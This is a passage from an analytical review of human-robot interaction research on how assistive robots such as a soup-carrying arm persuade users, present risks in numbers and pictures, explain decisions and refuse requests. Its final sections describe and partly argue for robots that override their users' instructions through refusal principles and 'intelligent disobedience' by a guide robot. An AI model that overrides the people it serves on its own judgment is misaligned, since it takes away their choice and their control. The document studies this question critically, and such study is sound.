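so it gives the command. With these rewards, another attempt is worth making only if it has more than a one in three chance of success. If the person ignores the command, HERB lowers its estimate of c in the same way. Suppose the 0.85 came from an 80 percent chance that c is 1 and a 10 percent chance each that it is 0.5 or 0. The new average is 0.17, and HERB gives way. The real planner looks further ahead, but in simulations it behaved much like this. It never spoke to a partner who adapted at once, gave a command to one who held out, and gave way to one who ignored the command as well.

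HERB gives way because further attempts are unlikely to work, not because the person might be right. Someone who keeps turning the table away from a sleeping dog has the same α as someone who is merely stubborn. The rewards stay at 20 and 15 however firmly either person holds out. A robot built this way can estimate how hard a preference will be to change without learning why the person holds it.

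The model likewise treats the assurance, "I think I know the best way of doing the task", as something that may raise the listener's α, regardless of what it claims. To measure the increase, the researchers had people play one round with a silent HERB and a second that began with the assurance. Most became highly adaptable in the second round, though some of the least adaptable did not change. But no group played the second round with a silent HERB, so practice may explain part of the change. In the second round, HERB also pushed for the opposite of the direction that had won the first. People who had settled on the better direction therefore heard HERB claim to know the best way while it pushed for the worse one.

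### How many people switched

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents each. They dropped people who already preferred HERB's direction, failed an attention check or left answers incomplete, and analysed the remaining 151. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. In every group HERB could push or give way. In one it could also give the command, and in another it could also give the assurance. Two follow-up studies then tried other sentences on 52 new people each:

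| What HERB could say | Study | Switched to HERB's way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Main | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | Main | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | Main | 100% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | Follow-up | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | Follow-up | 94% |

The command policy did significantly better than either of the others in the main experiment. The gap between 60 and 79 percent was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a real effect of that size could easily go undetected in groups of about 50.

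HERB gave the command only to people who didn't switch after the first disagreement, so the 100 percent includes people who switched without hearing it. Since 60 percent switched in the group where HERB said nothing, the command probably made the difference for about four people in ten.

The follow-ups are weaker evidence for giving reasons than they first appear. The researchers compared each new sentence with the original assurance, and found a significant improvement for the reason about the camera (p = 0.024) but not for the more assertive claim. The percentages imply that about 11 of 53 people resisted the original assurance, 5 of 52 the assertive claim and 3 of 52 the reason. We can't conclude from a difference of two people that a reason persuades more people than an assertive claim. The researchers also recruited the follow-up participants later, and didn't assign people at random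 between the old and new groups.

### What the switchers knew

Informed choice depends more on what people understood when they switched. Some who followed HERB's command made up reasons for it. One guessed correctly that HERB "wanted to see the doorway", another supposed that the person could move more easily than HERB could, and a third thought HERB "wanted to be in control". Only the person who guessed correctly had the actual reason to weigh against their own preference, and even that person couldn't be sure of it.

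People who heard about the camera were better informed. One explained that they had preferred the other direction "before knowing that the robot had a forward facing camera". But HERB's sentence doesn't mention what might go wrong if it can't see the door, or how likely that is. The word "need" is also too strong, because the researchers assume that HERB can still finish the task with its back to the door, only less well (15 rather than 20). A user who took the sentence literally would think that this method doesn't work at all.

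### Whether trust fell

After each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the robot was trustworthy. The researchers then used equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out a difference of more than half a point between groups. The data ruled out such a difference between the command group and the silent group, but not between the assurance group and the silent group. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the assurance "did not retain human trust".

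Failing the equivalence test doesn't show that the assurance lowered trust. Showing that would require a test for a difference. Suppose the assurance group's average were 0.2 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.2 points higher to 0.6 points lower. The test would fail because the range includes a drop of more than half a point, but the range also includes no drop at all. Even with a pass, the command might still have lowered trust in HERB by a few tenths of a point. In the follow-ups, trust was similar for the two versions of the assurance, and higher for the reason about the camera, but not significantly so (p = 0.095).

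### Why an assurance invites suspicion

The written comments give better evidence of a problem with the assurance than the ratings do. People who heard it wrote that HERB "thinks that he knows better than me" and that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". Making the assurance more assertive by dropping "I think" didn't help, and one person who heard that version decided the robot was wrong.

One explanation that Nikolaidis and colleagues offer is that people had no way to check the robot's claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the robot's way is better. A robot that is right would say "I know the best way" 95 percent of the time, and a robot with a faulty model would say it 90 percent of the time, because its model also rates its own way as best. After hearing the sentence, the user should raise the 60 percent to about 61. Now suppose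 the robot mentions its forward-facing camera, and the user looks and finds one. If that happens with 90 percent of the robots that are right and 30 percent of those that are wrong, the user should raise the 60 percent to about 82. The concrete reason is stronger evidence because a robot that is wrong is less likely to give one that the user can confirm.

This accounts for indifference to the assurance but not for the irritation. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people may have found it offensive to hear that the robot knew best without hearing why. The assurance places the robot's judgement above the user's. The researchers also wonder whether HERB lacked the authority or the human likeness to make the assurance convincing. Giving a robot more authority may not help, since *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises mixed findings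 on whether a robot's authority makes people comply.

### How far the table results carry over

The task made switching unusually easy. Participants were clicking on videos for a flat fee, so refusing to switch could only prolong the task, and the result didn't affect them afterwards. Their preference was also weak. The researchers had deliberately encouraged it by telling them that the table was already slightly rotated, which made the worse direction look closer. Someone who has carried their own soup for thirty years may be less willing to change their method.

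The designers also decided which direction was best. Participants had no priorities of their own that could have made the other direction right for them, and in the main experiment HERB never pushed for the worse option. Every switch therefore counts as an improvement, and the experiment can't distinguish people who judged well from people who did as they were told. For repeated tasks, Nikolaidis and colleagues raise the alternative of letting the person watch HERB fail to find the exit and draw their own conclusion. That would be suitable if failure meant a scraped door frame, but not if it meant someone being scalded.

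### Saying what a car is doing, or why

Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment in which drivers could check the car's reason by looking through the windscreen. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator with a car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. As it braked, the car said "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") or nothing.

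Students who heard only that the car was braking drove worst, running off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare announcement made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they stopped paying attention even to the steering, which was still their job. Drivers who heard a reason also rated the car higher on a scale of qualities such as "helpful" and "reliable" (24.3 against 21.4).

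In this experiment, giving a reason improved driving only when it accompanied "Car is braking", an announcement that did harm on its own. Among students who didn't hear that announcement, "Obstacle ahead" was no better than silence. Later papers, including the table study, nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that reasons improve driving. Running off the road was also the only one of six measures of driving that differed between groups, which makes a chance result more likely. The findings on emotion are even harder to use. Koo and colleagues write that higher scores mean better feelings and that drivers felt worst about the combined message, but they report a higher score for that message (15.57) than for the one they describe as the best liked (11.75).

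*When2Talk* (2026) summarises evidence that hearing why a car acts can improve people's understanding and trust compared with hearing only what it does. It adds that their reactions depend on the risk they perceive, how difficult the driving is and whether the explanation is correct. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers*, explanations raised trust only if the car gave them before it acted.

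These cars were explaining their own actions, and the drivers mostly had no rival plan, so the comparison with HERB is useful mainly for what it suggests about letting users check what a robot tells them. "Obstacle ahead" needs no supporting argument because the driver can see the obstacle. The soup arm could let the user check too, by tilting the bowl slightly towards them while it says how full the bowl is.

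### Orders that fail

HERB's success with commands doesn't extend to every kind of order. In two online studies, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, asked people to imagine being in a cleaning robot's way, 61 of them while loading luggage into a station locker and 93 while preparing for a party in their kitchen. The robot tried various approaches, and participants chose how they would respond.

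At the station, "Step aside!" was the only approach that did no better than stopping and waiting in silence. Commands, threats and nagging lowered trust and made people less willing to move than polite requests or explanations did. Nine people in the kitchen study said without being asked that they would switch the robot off if it did this. People found explanations like "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here" about as acceptable as a robot that just waited.

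"Let's rotate the table clockwise" invites a partner to join in, while "Step aside!" dismisses someone who is in the way. HERB also shared its partner's goal, whereas the cleaning robot asked people to interrupt their own work for it. Either difference could explain the opposite results, and so could politeness, because the explanation at the station began with "please" and the command did not. The participants in the station and kitchen scenarios also only said what they would do, and about 20 people rated each approach at the station and 32 in the kitchen.

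Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, found a similar dislike of commands among 335 people who competed with a delivery robot for a small lift in an online simulation. The robot was most effective when it asked politely after a text had led people to expect an assertive robot. The researchers describe earlier findings as mixed. Commands from robots have sometimes provoked reactance, the anger or contrariness people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, but in other studies they have got people to follow a robot's advice. Reactance to an order may make a user with a settled preference cling to the preferred method for reasons unrelated to its merits, a choice no better informed than giving in to the order.

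### A robot that discourages risk

Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the Rescue*, tested remarks similar to those a robot might use to warn a user about a preferred method. They had 172 students, mostly women of about 19, inflate 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump added a penny to the balloon's value, but any pump could burst it and lose the money in it. Students could cash in whenever they liked, and higher earnings earned them more tickets in a raffle for shopping vouchers. Some played alone, and others played beside Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot that either encouraged them to keep pumping ("Why did you stop pumping?") or cautioned them ("I think you are risking too much").

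Compared with playing alone, the encouraging robot had no detectable effect, but the discouraging robot reduced pumps by 37 percent, bursts by 33 percent and earnings by 36 percent, as calculated from the regression coefficients. Students who had a better impression of the robot cut back more.

Pepper's discouraging remarks were bad advice in this game, although Gummerum and colleagues present them as a promising way to reduce risky behaviour. The bursting point was equally likely to be any number up to about 128, so a player who always stops after n pumps earns about n × (1 − n/128) pence per balloon, which is highest at 64 pumps. Cutting back from 40 pumps to 25 lowers the average from 27.5 pence to 20.1. The discouraged students earned less, so the remarks evidently moved them further from the best stopping point. A student who hated bursting balloons might still have been happy to earn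 less in exchange for fewer bursts, but Pepper never told them the odds, and they had no way to know how much money they were losing by following its advice.

Students who played alone are an imperfect comparison group, because they had no robot in the room and described themselves as more willing to take risks than the other two groups did. The researchers asked about risk after the game, so the robot may have influenced the answers. The effect on pumping remained after adjusting for those answers, however, and students with the discouraging robot also pumped about 13 fewer times per balloon than those with the encouraging one. The finding that a few unexplained remarks can change how much risk people take looks fairly solid, at least for young students and small sums.

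### Where informing ends and pressure begins

A robot informs a user when it changes their beliefs about the options with claims they can check and weigh by their own priorities. It pressures them when it gets them to switch by other means, such as rank, repetition, embarrassment or making the preferred method tiresome to keep using. One sign that a robot is informing is that a user with different priorities could use what it says to reach the opposite conclusion. For example, a person who hears that HERB can't see the door might reply that the door is wide and that they will steer. A person who hears only "I know the best way" can only decide whether to believe it.

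By this standard, the silent HERB was also pressuring people. The table didn't move while the robot and the participant disagreed, and 60 percent of participants gave up their direction without hearing a reason to. A soup arm that stopped whenever the user asked it to go faster would be pressuring the user too.

There is still a reasonable case for giving orders. They are quick, which matters when the bowl is already tipping. They also make clear what the robot is trying to get the user to do, whereas carefully chosen true facts can steer someone who thinks they are deciding freely. Two people moving a sofa tell each other "turn it this way" without giving reasons, and neither feels wronged. HERB also gave way to people who ignored its order, so they still had a choice.

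The comparison is flawed because people moving a sofa can ask "why?" and get an answer, and they have some idea of each other's competence, while HERB's partners had neither advantage. An order also works about as well when the robot is mistaken, as Pepper's remarks did, and a mistaken robot cannot detect that it should withhold the order. This seems to me the stronger consideration whenever there are a few seconds to spare, because a reason gives the user at least some chance of catching the error.

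Another defence of pressure is that users sometimes want it. Someone who knows that they get impatient when hungry might tell the arm in the morning not to let them rush the soup at dinner. If the arm then argues with them in the evening, it is applying pressure that they chose when they were thinking clearly. This is hard to object to, provided they can also call it off. But the defence doesn't cover a robot whose manufacturer or care home chose the pressure for them. The health robots reviewed in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) use techniques such as appeals to reciprocity and messages tailored to the individual, and one robot called a caregiver over Skype when the user missed a dose of medication. The call might save a life, but it also gives the patient a motive for taking the pill that is unrelated to whether the pill is worth its side effects.

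A robot that gives reasons can still pressure the user. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, people watched videos of automated driving with different styles of explanation, and both rational and emotional explanations lowered the risk they perceived. An emotional explanation could calm a passenger without telling them anything about the danger. Repeating true figures to someone who has already heard them and decided is also pressure.

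The distinction is still workable even though no wording is neutral. Every sentence has to put something first, and a robot that stays silent favours whatever the user was going to do anyway. But influence comes in degrees, and researchers can measure whether it depends on how good the advice is. It did in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, where participants rejected most of the robot's bad routes. Asking people whether they felt persuaded is a poor substitute for that measurement. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), one participant found the robot not persuasive at all but had followed all three of its suggestions.

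A robot can combine an order with a reason. HERB could have said, "Let's turn clockwise. With my back to the door I can't see it, and I might hit the frame. I can still do it your way if you prefer." This is as clear as the command, but it also states the consequence and drops the false "need". None of the table experiments tested this combination. It would probably have persuaded fewer than 100 percent of people to switch, since some would have accepted the offer to do it their way. In an emergency, the robot could give the order first and the rest afterwards. When there is time, the user would also want to know how likely HERB is to hit the frame.

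## Presenting risks and costs in numbers, words and pictures

The soup arm can describe the same risk truthfully in several ways, and people may choose differently depending on which one they hear. If it spills 4 bowls in 100 when it goes fast and 1 in 100 when it goes slowly, it could say any of these:

| Form | What the arm could say | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | "Fast is four times as likely to spill" | How often either way spills |
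| Absolute difference | "Fast spills 3 more bowls in 100" | How often the slow way spills |
| Both frequencies | "Fast spills 4 bowls in 100, slow spills 1" | Nothing about the rates |
| Positive frame | "96 of 100 fast bowls arrive safely" | How the slow way compares |
| Number needed | "33 slow trips prevent one spill" | How often either way spills |
| Verbal label | "A spill is unlikely" | What "unlikely" means |

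A user who hears only that a robot arm is "four times as likely" to spill a bowl when it moves fast can't tell how much risk the speed adds. The phrase is true of a clumsy arm that spills 40 bowls in 100 when fast and 10 in 100 when slow, and of a careful arm that spills 4 in 10,000 when fast and 1 in 10,000 when slow. Suppose moving fast saves 25 seconds per bowl. The clumsy arm should then move fast only for users who think a spill is less bad than 83 seconds of waiting, while the careful arm should move fast for anyone who thinks a spill is less bad than 23 hours of waiting.

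### Relative and absolute risks

Most of the research on these formats comes from medicine. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 100 studies of how people respond to differences between probabilities. Relative differences, such as a treatment that "cuts the risk in half", influenced people more than absolute ones. An earlier systematic review, summarised in *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings*, found that people understood both formats equally well, but that relative reductions seemed misleadingly large and were more persuasive. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, reports that relative risks also reduce understanding. In either case, a robot that says "four times as likely" would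 probably persuade more users to accept the slow carry without helping them understand the choice.

Describing a benefit in relative rather than absolute terms can have a large effect on what people choose. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Malenka and colleagues in which 57 percent of patients chose a medicine when they read about its benefit in relative terms, but only 15 percent did when they read about it in absolute terms.

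Farmer and colleagues also ran their own experiment on the BBC News website and analysed answers from 1,093 readers. Some readers of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50 percent. Others read that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. When 189 readers of the relative version estimated the actual risks, their median answers were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the correct figures. But individual readers were typically wrong by 11 points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower one, and 30 of the 189 gave a higher risk for people who ate more mushrooms. Readers given the actual risks mostly remembered them exactly, and found the story just as interesting and easy to follow.

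The result is unsurprising, because the study compares remembering numbers with guessing them, but a robot's user would also have to guess any numbers the robot left out. The readers were volunteers with an average age of 52, and four in five had a degree. People with less practice at reading statistics might do worse with either version.

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* lists the use of relative instead of absolute risks as a form of non-honesty. Its example is the claim that breast screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 25 percent, when the same data show 1 fewer death per 1,000 women, which implies a fall from 4 deaths to 3.

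Farmer and colleagues suggest that a relative risk may be appropriate, instead of an absolute one, when a danger is rare but severe and easy to avoid, for example by wearing a seatbelt. A robot may do better to give the absolute risk over the whole time the user will keep the habit. If carrying soup quickly scalds someone once in 10,000 trips, a user who has soup every day has about a 30 percent chance of at least one scald in ten years.

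The number needed, a familiar format in medicine, is the number of people who must take a treatment for one to benefit. According to the decision-aid guide, patients often misunderstand it, and it may make treatments seem more effective. This matters for the threshold of 14 minutes per spill, which is the same quantity in other units. Preventing one spill takes 33 slow trips at 25 extra seconds each, or about 14 minutes. Users might find minutes easier to understand than numbers of trips, but the arm should still give both spill rates along with the threshold.

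### Framing and verbal labels

Saying that 96 of 100 bowls arrive safely is as accurate as saying that 4 spill, but it makes the fast carry sound better. Farmer and colleagues describe a trial by Perneger and Agoritsas in which doctors judged whether a new drug with more side effects than existing ones was effective. Sixty-eight percent judged it effective when they read that it lowered mortality by 2 percentage points, compared with 52 percent when the same change was presented as an increase in survival and 94 percent when it was presented as a relative reduction in mortality.

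One explanation is that people take the choice of frame as a hint. A doctor who stresses the deaths from a treatment may seem to be advising against it. Similarly, an arm that mentions only the safe arrivals appears to recommend the fast carry, even if its designer did not intend this. The arm can avoid this by saying, "Of 100 fast bowls, 4 spill and 96 arrive safely. Of 100 slow ones, 1 spills and 99 arrive safely." Because this is long, the arm might say it once and use a shorter version afterwards.

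Verbal labels are shorter than numbers, but their meaning varies from person to person. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who read about side effects in words alone gave higher and less accurate estimates of the risks than people who read words and numbers together. The difference was greatest for low risks, so a user who hears that a spill is "unlikely" may imagine a chance far higher than 4 in 100. With words alone, estimates were also less accurate when the information was tailored to the individual than when it was generic. Adding numbers removed that difference, so a robot that personalises its warnings has a particular reason to include numbers.

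If a user dislikes numbers, the robot could find out what its words mean to that person. In *Words and numbers*, medical and journalism students placed phrases such as "unlikely" and "a chance" on a scale from 0 to 10. A household robot could ask its user to do the same during setup.

### Frequencies and pictures

The review that compared relative and absolute reductions also found that people understood "15 out of 100" better than "15 percent". Sukkerd and colleagues' robot could use this format by reporting 0.4 expected collisions per trip as "about 4 collisions in every 10 trips". *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial on interpreting diagnostic tests, supports frequencies for a single test but found that odds made the risk clearer after several tests in a row.

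Pictures can make frequencies easier to grasp. An icon array for the fast carry would show 100 small bowls, with 4 coloured in. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people rated medical information as less difficult when it was shown in icons than when it was written as frequencies (3.04 against 4.07 in a breast cancer scenario, and 2.89 against 3.65 in a hypertension scenario). With icons, they also distinguished better between the probabilities in the two scenarios. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* cites several other studies in which graphs or icon arrays improved judgements and decisions.

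An arm with a screen could show one array for each speed, with the extra 25 seconds beside them. The arrays wouldn't help a user who can't see the screen, and they don't show where the soup would land. A clear number can also fail to convey how serious a risk is. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients often regard a fracture risk of 20 percent or more as low or intermediate. The arm may therefore also need to describe the consequences of a spill, especially if the user would have trouble cleaning the floor.

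### How far the medical findings apply to robots

The robot experiments by Sukkerd, Luebbers and their colleagues gave people figures about a robot's choices, but neither compared relative with absolute risks or positive with negative frames. Applying the medical findings to the soup arm is therefore an extrapolation. It is probably reliable for relative risks, because they leave out the baseline risk whether a doctor or a robot presents them. It is less reliable for the advice to use frequencies or pictures, since patients can usually reread a leaflet, but the arm's user may hear one sentence while doing something else.

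Robot users also learn from experience. A patient decides about an operation once, but a robot arm carries soup to its user every day. If the arm spills on 4 in 100 fast carries, there is a 44 percent chance that it won't spill at all in the first 20. A user who has seen no spills may reasonably wonder whether the warning was exaggerated. The arm could explain that 20 carries without a spill are common at this rate.

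### Stating the robot's own uncertainty

A user who hears "4 in 100" learns that the next trip may or may not end in a spill, but not how reliable the figure is. Suppose the arm has made 50 fast carries with 2 spills, and 100 slow carries with 1. A standard 95 percent range (the Wilson interval) puts the true rate between about 1 and 13 in 100 for fast carries, and between about 0.2 and 5 in 100 for slow ones. These ranges overlap so much that the slow carry might not be safer. If the arm had spilled 200 times in 5,000 fast carries, the range would be 3.5 to 4.6 in 100, and the arm could just say "4 in 100".

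With so little data, it may be clearest for the arm to state its record: "I've spilled 2 of 50 bowls going fast and 1 of 100 going slowly. That's too few to be sure that slow is safer." This tells the user both the rates and how much evidence there is. However, people often focus on the first number in a ratio and ignore the second, which *Beyond Fracture Probability* calls denominator neglect. They might compare only the 2 and the 1 and conclude that the arm spills twice as often when it goes fast. The arm should therefore add that the rates are about 4 in 100 and 1 in 100.

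A range based on past trips doesn't account for new conditions. If the user buys a wider bowl, the old record may no longer apply, however long it is. The arm should then say "I haven't carried this bowl before" instead of quoting a precise rate for the old bowl.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with help from an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described in words how likely each diagnosis was, and in the other it gave numbers with detailed justifications. People performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the numbers and justifications were particularly helpful in those cases. Daphne always gave the two together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It does suggest that a robot should say more when it is unsure.

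### Sentences, maps and decision trees in a car

The form of an explanation can also affect whether people notice that a robot is wrong. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and gave a reason in one of three forms:

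- a sentence, such as one that recommends going straight on because that is the shortest way to the destination
- a feature-importance map, which highlights parts of the camera image that supposedly led to the suggestion
- a decision tree, a chart of true-or-false questions with the path to the suggestion highlighted.

About 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers had told participants that the reasons given for wrong suggestions would mention something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio.

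Participants preferred sentences to maps, and maps to decision trees. They also followed bad advice less often with sentences than with maps (p = 0.002). Silva and colleagues write that sentences led to fewer mistakes than both other forms, but the only significant difference they report in following bad advice is between sentences and maps. Decision trees took longest to read, yet people who used them were less likely to make consecutive mistakes. The researchers suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong.

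These results depend on how the researchers marked the errors. A bad sentence mentioned the weather, whereas a bad map highlighted the sky, which may be harder to spot. A real car with an outdated map would instead say "because it is the shortest path", the kind of reason that participants had learned to accept. The study therefore shows how well people detect a known warning sign in each form, which is easier than detecting a mistake in a robot's model.

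Some participants recognised a bad suggestion and followed it anyway. When the goal was just to the left and the car wrongly suggested turning left, they hoped the direct way would work this time. A robot's user might do the same with a preferred method, and a clearer explanation might not change that.

### Fitting the form to the person

People don't always perform best with the form they prefer. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) gives early results from 17 people in the driving study. Five performed best with something other than sentences, and several performed worst with the form they preferred. But when Silva and colleagues grouped the 30 participants by preferred form, they found no significant differences in performance.

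They then built a system that weighs preference against performance. It records which forms a person has disliked and which have led to wrong turns, and turns these records into two sets of probabilities for choosing the next form. It mixes them as follows:

d = λ × d_preference + (1 − λ) × d_performance

A neural network predicts where the person will turn. If it predicts the correct turn, λ is the probability it assigns to that turn. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus the probability it assigns to that turn. So the system mostly follows the person's preference when a mistake seems unlikely, and their past performance when one seems likely.

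Suppose a driver's preferences give maps a probability of 0.7 and sentences 0.2, while their performance gives maps 0.1 and sentences 0.6. If the network predicts a 90 percent chance that the driver will turn correctly, the probability of showing a map is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If it predicts a 90 percent chance of a wrong turn, λ, the weight on preferences, falls to 0.1. The probability of a map then falls to 0.16, and the probability of a sentence rises to 0.56.

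Sixty new participants each tried this balanced system and one alternative. They followed less bad advice with the balanced system than with one that considered only their preferences (p = 0.02), and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04). They also followed less bad advice with it than with a system that chose the form at random (p = 0.03), and they preferred the balanced system (p = 0.04). But each of these comparisons had only 12 participants, and the researchers tested at least four measures each time. None of these results would remain significant after correcting for four tests.

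The balanced system did not differ significantly from one that always used sentences. Silva and colleagues conclude that the balanced system will not do worse than the best single form, but twelve people are too few to establish that. They also found no significant difference between the balanced system and one that considered only performance, in a comparison with 24 people.

A more basic limitation is that the system needs the right turn to be specified before it can predict a mistake. A car with that information would have no reason to give bad advice. For the soup arm, the right answer also depends on the user's priorities. If a designer counted every request for a fast carry as a mistake, the same method would learn which form of explanation is best at making each person give in.

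### Explanations from a guide robot

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested spoken explanations on a four-legged robot that guides people by a harness. A language model turned information about obstacles and the planned route into phrases of no more than eight words. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. All of them walked two routes under each of three conditions and then rated the robot:

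| What the robot described | Time between explanations | Mean satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned route, from more camera frames | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 3.74 and 3.26 was significant (p = 0.038). The difference between 3.74 and 3.30 had a p of 0.023 before correction and about 0.069 after. Trust was higher with the three-second version than with the two-second version (3.81 against 3.49), but this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.063). The study therefore gives some evidence against the more frequent explanations, although that condition also used more camera frames. It doesn't establish that describing the route helps.

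Trust and satisfaction were very strongly correlated (r = 0.949). Young and colleagues take this as a sign that better explanations are critical for trust, but participants rated both after the same walk, so how well the walk went could have affected both ratings. The robot's camera system missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. The researchers didn't measure whether any version of the explanations helped people walk more safely.

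The comments show a conflict between what users like and what they need to know. Both visually impaired participants trusted the robot more because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But the versions that described the route sometimes announced turns that didn't exist. A robot that admitted uncertainty might have earned less trust from both participants but would have given them a reason to check before turning.

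Both of them also preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, which one said were hard to picture while walking. Two sighted participants preferred exact distances. The preference for words is consistent with the medical evidence for numbers, because "chair coming up" only has to prepare someone for a movement, while a user deciding whether 25 seconds is worth 3 spills needs the numbers.

### How much detail to give

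More detail seems most useful when the robot is uncertain, as in the spacecraft experiment, or when the user has just made a mistake, as with the decision trees. At other times, a short sentence is quicker to understand, and people tend to like it. This suggests that the soup arm should start with both spill rates and the time difference, and provide the history of past trips if the user asks or the figures are uncertain.

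There is little evidence for any particular amount of information. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports no large effects from adapting the content of a rescue robot's messages, and leaves explanations of the robot's confidence for future work. In the guide-robot study, sighted participants found an explanation every two seconds excessive, but the two visually impaired participants did not. The researchers suggest that these two needed the information to stay oriented. Two people are too few to confirm this, though they are closer to the intended users than the ten sighted participants, who wore eye masks. Many studies of automated systems also don't ask people to judge a proposal. Participants did so in only six (35 percent) of the studies covered by the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator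 Performance*.

Researchers also need to measure more than what people like. In the driving study, participants gave better feedback during the task to the system that considered only their preferences than to the balanced one, although they followed more bad advice when using the preference-only system. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator and separately measured performance, workload, trust, situational awareness and preference.

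## Refusing a request and letting the user overrule the refusal

The soup arm can give both spill rates and recommend the slow carry, and the user may still choose the fast one. In an ordinary trade-off, the arm should then carry the soup fast. But it has to decline if the user asks for something it can't do or something that could scald a guest. A refusal takes away the user's choice, so it needs stronger reasons than advice does. The user also needs to know whether anything they say could change the arm's decision.

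### Five tests before accepting a request

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a request must meet before a robot accepts it. These are the conditions with examples for the soup arm:

| Test | Question for the robot | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | Carry a pan of a kind the arm has never handled |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | Lift a pot that is too heavy |
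| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | Fetch the soup while the arm is holding a full kettle |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | Obey a visitor's child |
| Permissibility | Would it break a principle? | Swing hot soup over a guest |

What the user needs to hear next depends on which test fails. If the arm lacks the knowledge, someone could teach it. If it is busy, the user wants to know when it will be free, and if it doesn't take orders from this person, they want to know whose permission would be enough. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, illustrates what happens without the last two tests. One robot follows any stranger who says "follow me", and another fetches a floor plank by ripping a board off the neighbour's fence.

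In Briggs and Scheutz's program, the robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and no principle permits it to decline. It obeys a supervisor in ordinary matters, and an administrator can also give reserved orders. The only such principle is safety, which permits the robot to decline anything that could harm a person or the robot itself.

They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because there was "no support ahead". The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked. Because the robot had explained its refusal, the person could address the danger, but the robot could not check the promise.

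The principle is also too crude for most households because it ignores probability. A soup arm that refused to do anything that could cause harm would refuse both the fast carry and the slow one, which still spills 1 bowl in 100. A usable version needs a threshold, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Briggs and Scheutz present the program as a proof of concept, and wrote its explanations by hand for each kind of failure.

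### The guide dog at the kerb

If a guide dog's handler says "forward" when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Trainers teach dogs to do this, and researchers call it intelligent disobedience, because the dog goes against the instruction to serve the handler's deeper aim of staying safe. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that robots should be able to do the same. The argument builds on a five-step model that Mirsky and Stone (2021) describe in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*. A robot guide would go through the steps like this:

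1. **Global objectives:** It has a standing goal of keeping the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives:** It works out what the handler wants now, such as reaching the bakery.
3. **Plan recognition:** It infers how the handler means to get there, perhaps by turning left and crossing the main road.
4. **Consistency check:** It compares this plan with both goals and finds that the handler can't cross that road safely.
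5. **Mediation:** It suggests another route, asks a question or, if necessary, acts against the instruction.

The left turn is harmless in itself, so a robot that checked only the immediate instruction would accept it. Looking ahead to the crossing lets the robot object while the handler can still choose another route.

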